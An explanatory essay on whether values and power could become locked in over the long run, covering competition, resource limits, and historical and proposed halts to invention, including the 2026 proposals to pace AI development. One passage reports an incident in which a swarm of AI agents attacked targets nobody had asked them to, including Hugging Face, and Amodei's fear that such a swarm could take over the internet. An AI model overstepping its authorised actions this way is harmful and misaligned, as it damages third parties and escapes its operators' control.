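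Few people would want the result. As Karnofsky reads Hanson, people in such a world would work for nearly their whole lives just to survive. This would happen without anyone choosing it, and no single ruler could reverse it.

Selection might also never finish, because some contests work like rock-paper-scissors. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, and each becomes common and then gives way to the one that beats it, in a cycle that takes several years. Values could cycle in the same way without any new inventions. Strict societies might outcompete trusting ones, corrupt ones might weaken strict ones from within, and trusting ones might outgrow corrupt ones.

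If defence were much easier than attack, selection would stop much earlier. A society that could hold its star system against anyone could keep values that made it slow, lazy or few in number, and its faster-growing neighbours could only settle the empty systems before it did. Competition would then matter mainly during settlement, and the settlers' values would last. The selection Hanson describes would continue only if the frontier stayed open or societies could displace their neighbours.

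### Aliens and shrinking resources

Contact with aliens is another possible cause of change outside any civilization's control. Hanson expects it in roughly a billion years, far beyond the span that lock-in requires. MacAskill puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent if life here dies out or intelligence never evolves again. Both estimates are guesses, and Karnofsky notes that there are no signs of intelligent life beyond Earth so far.

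If two technologically mature civilizations met, they would have nearly the same capabilities, since the laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere. Neither could surprise the other with new inventions, so contact need not resemble the European arrival in the Americas. Bostrom uses that as an example of a civilization destroyed by inventions made elsewhere, since Europeans had ships and weapons that the people they met did not. One mature civilization might still have a thousand times as many stars as the other, but if stars are easy to defend, even that might matter only near the border.

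The other is shortage, which has toppled many governments. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Bostrom cites, attributes past collapses partly to deforestation, ruined soil and overhunting. He warns of "creeping normalcy", in which people overlook a decline because each year is only slightly worse than the last. A civilization that lost 0.01 per cent of its usable materials a year might not notice for decades, but would lose more than 60 per cent of them over 10,000 years. Karnofsky expects advanced technology to reduce this kind of disruption to very low levels, and thinks digital people would need so little that they might not run short for billions of years.

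That holds only if they limit their numbers. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years. A civilization with a radius of 1,000 light years would add only 23 per cent to its volume in that time, even if it expanded at the speed of light. Population growth would eventually have to slow to the rate of expansion, either because people agreed to limit it or because they ran out of room. If nobody could enforce an agreement, groups that broke it would outnumber those that kept it, and shortage would bring back the competition that Hanson describes.

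Energy would eventually run down too. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, while the smallest stars last for trillions. If two societies divided a galaxy equally by present brightness, one taking the bright stars and the other the dim ones, they would begin as equals. After ten billion years, the society with the bright stars would be nearly out of fuel and would have to buy energy from its neighbour, attack it or dwindle. Astronomers could predict this enormous shift in power from the start, and it would require no invention or mistake.

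### Settled without standing still

A world can keep changing and still have few possible futures. Bostrom writes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must "either become static or else start repeating itself". A system with five states that changes once a year has to revisit one of them by its sixth year. If each state always leads to the same next one, the system then repeats the same sequence of states indefinitely.

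Bostrom doesn't think history works like this. The universe had a beginning and has moved in one direction since, as its entropy, roughly its disorder, increases. Humans have existed for perhaps 200,000 years, which isn't nearly long enough to have tried every possible arrangement. Even without those objections, the time before a repetition could be extremely long. A world fully described by 300 yes-or-no facts would have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

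Politics may have relatively few states that matter. Bostrom observes that a system with infinitely many states might have only finitely many that people could tell apart. If there were just twenty kinds of political order worth distinguishing, the world would have to return to an earlier one by its twentieth change. But it wouldn't have to follow the same path from there, because two federations can differ in other ways and chance plays a part. Repeated coin tosses, for example, keep returning to heads and tails without settling into a pattern.

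Even if changes in the balance of power happen by chance, their long-run pattern can be predictable. Suppose the mature world has either one dominant state or a balance among many. In any century, a balance has a 10 per cent chance of giving way to dominance, and a dominant state has a 30 per cent chance of breaking up. Over the long run, the world spends a quarter of its centuries under a dominant state. The starting point has little effect after a thousand years, when the chance of finding a dominant state is about 25.5 per cent if the world began with one and 24.8 per cent if it began with a balance.

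Empires in this world would rise and fall forever, and nobody could predict who would be in charge in a given distant century. Yet the share of time each power ruled over the long run would never change, and nobody alive at the start could affect the distant future. MacAskill's opponents have this kind of world in mind when they claim that the effects of present actions will wash out.

The cycle could also end if a dominant state found a way to make itself permanent. Even if dominant states had only a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of doing so, the cycle would end after about 400,000 years on average.

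## Could people delay or halt the end of invention?

Estimates of when inventions will run out assume that people keep looking for them. Bostrom makes the same assumption in his completion conjecture, which applies only if research does not effectively cease. But one government might forbid research, or many might agree to slow it down, and either could delay technological maturity for years or prevent it permanently.

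People could slow or stop invention for opposite reasons. A ruler who stops it to protect his position rules out other futures early, because no new invention can then dislodge him. A society that slows it to give itself more time to make decisions keeps several futures possible for longer. In the first few years, it might be hard to tell which was happening.

### Is continued invention inevitable?

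Some critics think that writers on existential risk have ruled out a halt too quickly. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed course whatever people want. They say the field's main texts treat dangerous inventions as the natural result of almost autonomous progress and dismiss attempts to stop them as impossible, undesirable or not worth the effort. They cite the completion conjecture as an example.

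The charge is only partly fair to Bostrom. He says in the same paper that technology can set the ground rules of history without any strong form of determinism being true, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time or not at all. His claim is about where research ends up if it continues.

A subtler kind of determinism holds that competition will almost certainly lead states to build anything that offers a strong strategic advantage. Cremer and Kemp reply that history doesn't fit this theory neatly. Glass and steam engines had ceremonial uses for centuries before anyone put them to practical ones. Early water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners switched to steam because it let them build in towns full of poor workers. These cases show that the timing of a technology depends on society, but not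 that people can avoid a capability forever, since glass and steam were eventually put to practical use.

Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as their example of deliberate restraint. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. But the convention allows peaceful uses, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain. Cloud seeding had also never proved very effective as a weapon, so governments gave up little. Restraint was harder with biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for almost two decades.

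Restraining a few dangerous inventions might be easier than stopping research altogether. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers first map which possible technologies lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Governments could then restrain only the dangerous branches. He compares this to repairing a car, where the owner can't guess which of thousands of parts has failed, but a good mechanic has a mental map of what the parts do and which ones tend to break.

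A map that good would also show how close people were to the end of invention, which nobody can now estimate. It would have to include inventions that nobody has thought of. It would also be just as useful to someone who wanted to build a banned weapon. Bans on single technologies also get harder to enforce as advances in neighbouring fields make the banned inventions easier to make.

### Stopping invention to keep power

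Tokugawa Japan is the usual example of a government that gave up a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603, after more than a century of civil war. In Jared Diamond's account, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, the government confined gun-making to a few towns, then required a licence for each gun, then licensed only guns for its own use, and finally cut its orders until few working guns were left. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed.

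Historians dispute how far the suppression went. David Howell, among others, has noted that villagers kept large numbers of guns throughout the period, mainly to drive off or kill animals that ate their crops, and that lords kept guns in their arsenals. On this reading, guns remained common but Japan stopped fighting wars, and the government mostly controlled who could own guns and for what purpose. The motive is also uncertain. Warriors may have resented a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, but a regime that had just won a civil war had good reason to disarm its rivals anyway.

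In both versions, it is unclear how much the restrictions helped the regime, which lasted 265 years. It had other controls, such as making lords spend alternate years in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The restrictions applied to only one country, and foreign gunsmiths kept improving their weapons. The shoguns fell 15 years after the American fleet appeared.

A worldwide halt would remove the threat from foreign gunsmiths. Bostrom calls the result a plateau, in which technology rises somewhat above today's level and then stays there permanently. He doubts that physical limits or sheer difficulty would cause one, which leaves a decision to stop. He sees four problems with that:

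- Enough people would have to turn against invention to overcome what looks like an inexorable process.
- The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement.
- It would have to survive for tens of thousands of years or longer.
- The means of enforcing it, such as global surveillance or mind control, must not transform human life as thoroughly as the forbidden technology would have.

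A halt to research would be very hard to sustain. If each of 200 countries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of restarting research in any year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 18 per cent, and the halt would last about five years on average. A single world government would do better, but to have an even chance of maintaining the halt for 10,000 years, its yearly risk of failure would have to be no more than about 1 in 14,400. That is nearly fifty times lower than the average historical empire's yearly risk of ending.

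Bostrom still considers a plateau more likely to last than a cycle of collapse and recovery, because a very stable political system might choose to preserve the status quo. A ruler without foreign rivals would have more reason to do so. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the threat of invasion pushes insecure rulers to accept new technology, and a world government would not face that threat.

Finnveden and colleagues explain why stagnation would make such a regime easier to maintain. Machines that enforce a constitution have to keep learning as the world changes, and what they learn might gradually alter their values. They would have little to learn in a stagnant world. A very cautious institution could even forbid philosophical reasoning that might lead its machines to doubt its principles.

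The danger of halting invention depends on when it happens. A civilization that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth, which the expanding Sun will make uninhabitable in a few billion years. That is too far off to matter to a regime that wants to last a million years, but a large eruption or asteroid impact could come much sooner and throw up enough dust to block sunlight for several years. Finnveden and colleagues expect a well-prepared AI civilization to survive this by using energy sources that don't depend on the Sun, but a regime would have to develop them before it stopped inventing.

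If AI research stopped today, soldiers could still refuse orders and leaders would still die. A ruler would therefore do best to stop it after acquiring loyal machines and reliable energy, but before a rival found a way to defeat them.

### Slowing down to decide

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a slower route to a settled future. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, a state he calls existential security. It would then begin a "long reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its future should be. MacAskill's proposal for collective reflection is similar.

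A long reflection would probably require some restraint, though not a ban on research. People could hardly deliberate for a century if a new weapon upset the balance of power every six months. They would also have to postpone anything that settled the outcome in advance, such as one group sending out probes to claim other star systems.

Cremer and Kemp object to putting safety before reflection. People need some idea of humanity's potential to judge whether the threats to it are small, and the reflection is supposed to give them that idea. Reaching safety also means choosing between values. Someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology would see slower technological progress as a danger, while others would see faster progress as one. Cremer and Kemp also ask who Ord means when he writes that "we" will have time to think.

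They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some futures, such as a nuclear winter. This agreement justifies guarding against a few disasters before the discussion starts, but it does not settle how much surveillance people should accept in return.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society could become stable gradually while still working out its values. It could start with a few stable features, perhaps permanent bans on certain weapons, and add more over hundreds of years as it became surer of its values. There might never be a single moment of lock-in. They note that the same process could happen with only a small group in power. A dozen people could reflect carefully for centuries and still impose their own values on everyone else.

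A period of reflection also keeps the future open only while its outcome is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues think most people might reach fairly similar conclusions after enough thought. If well-informed observers could predict those conclusions now, the long-run future would already be largely settled, and the discussion would only reveal it.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to improve AI more slowly. He thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. However, Cunningham and colleagues' estimates suggest that this feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining.

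His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

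Amodei did not ask for a halt, but he argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He also wanted the public to have more time to discuss how to use AI, which is the closest his plan comes to a long reflection.

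If only the leader slowed down, its lead would shrink and a rival could overtake it. In the earlier example, where a six-month lead made the leader four times as capable, a leader that waited three months while its rival kept going would be only twice as capable. If everyone slowed down equally, the lead would still be six months long but would give the leader a much smaller advantage in capability, making it harder for the leader to secure its place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to prevent China from overtaking the United States and its allies, and supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

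OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators. But the blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response was to call the proposal a "Cold War playbook". He adds that some readers suspected a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, while others thought that only stopping AI entirely would be enough.

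Amodei (2026) reported some progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry, and the American government had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and limit the speed of AI development.

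One of its provisions is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version and delay one large training run by six weeks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the 60-to-90-day period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Delaying the training run would gain only two or three days. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Those for the 60-to-90-day period generously assume that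 the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

If Lifland is right, the waiting period would provide less than half of even the shorter delay Amodei wanted. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

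The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that modest measures would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he supports several of Amodei's proposals, including leaving American states free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, but says Amodei asserts rather than shows that careful work can make the risks very small. He also thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself.

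### Who would enforce a halt?

A slowdown gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts. If algorithms keep improving as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips by the electricity they use, but 41 would fit in a small room. Governments could also ban research on better algorithms, but then inspectors would have to monitor people working on ordinary computers.

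A two-year slowdown among a few companies with huge data centres might need only evaluators and a law. A thousand-year halt would need a body that could search any building in any country and that no country could defy. Such a body could just as easily keep a religion, a border or a ruling family in place forever. People who wanted the halt only to gain time to think about whether anyone should have that much power would already have created it.

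Cremer and Kemp give reasons to expect this power to outlast its purpose. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp say the act broadly supports the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and to greatly expand military secrecy. They also blame the routine use of emergency powers for the end of the Roman Republic and of Germany's Weimar Republic.

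These cases went badly, but emergency powers sometimes end. Britain's government took sweeping powers in 1940, and voters still removed it in 1945. Some wartime controls lasted years longer, including identity cards, which remained until 1952.

Harsh enforcement could also create more people willing to cause a catastrophe. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of those who would destroy civilization, though a novel isn't evidence for this. If the effect is real, an enforcer that doubled the number of such people would have to halve its failure rate to keep the world equally safe.

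### Time limits, reviews and divided control

People could design a halt to expire unless they renewed it. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and the limit held for about three centuries, while other officials and the Senate were powerful enough to enforce it. In 82 BCE Sulla, backed by an army, became dictator with no time limit. Parts of the Patriot Act also had expiry dates. Congress made most of the expiring surveillance provisions permanent in 2006, but let three others lapse in 2020. These examples suggest that a time limit works only if someone other than the person in power can enforce it.

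Biologists have shown that a short halt can end as planned. In 1974, a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and work resumed. The pause needed no police enforcement, but it covered few laboratories, lasted less than a year and gave no one a known military advantage.

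Review clauses have a weaker record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They may have been right, but the review made a temporary arrangement permanent.

The default outcome of a review may matter more than how often reviews take place. Suppose three independent bodies review a halt every ten years, and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to continue it. If the halt ends unless all three renew it, it has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving the first review and less than a 4 per cent chance of surviving five. If it continues unless all three vote to end it, it would last about 1,250 years on average. Under either rule, a government that controlled all three bodies could continue the halt.

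Divided control makes that harder. One close precedent for dividing control with the help of inspectors is a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles. Under it, American inspectors worked for 13 years at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, and their counterparts did the same in Utah. Neither country could use the arrangement to dominate the other, but neither could make it last. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which ended its limits.
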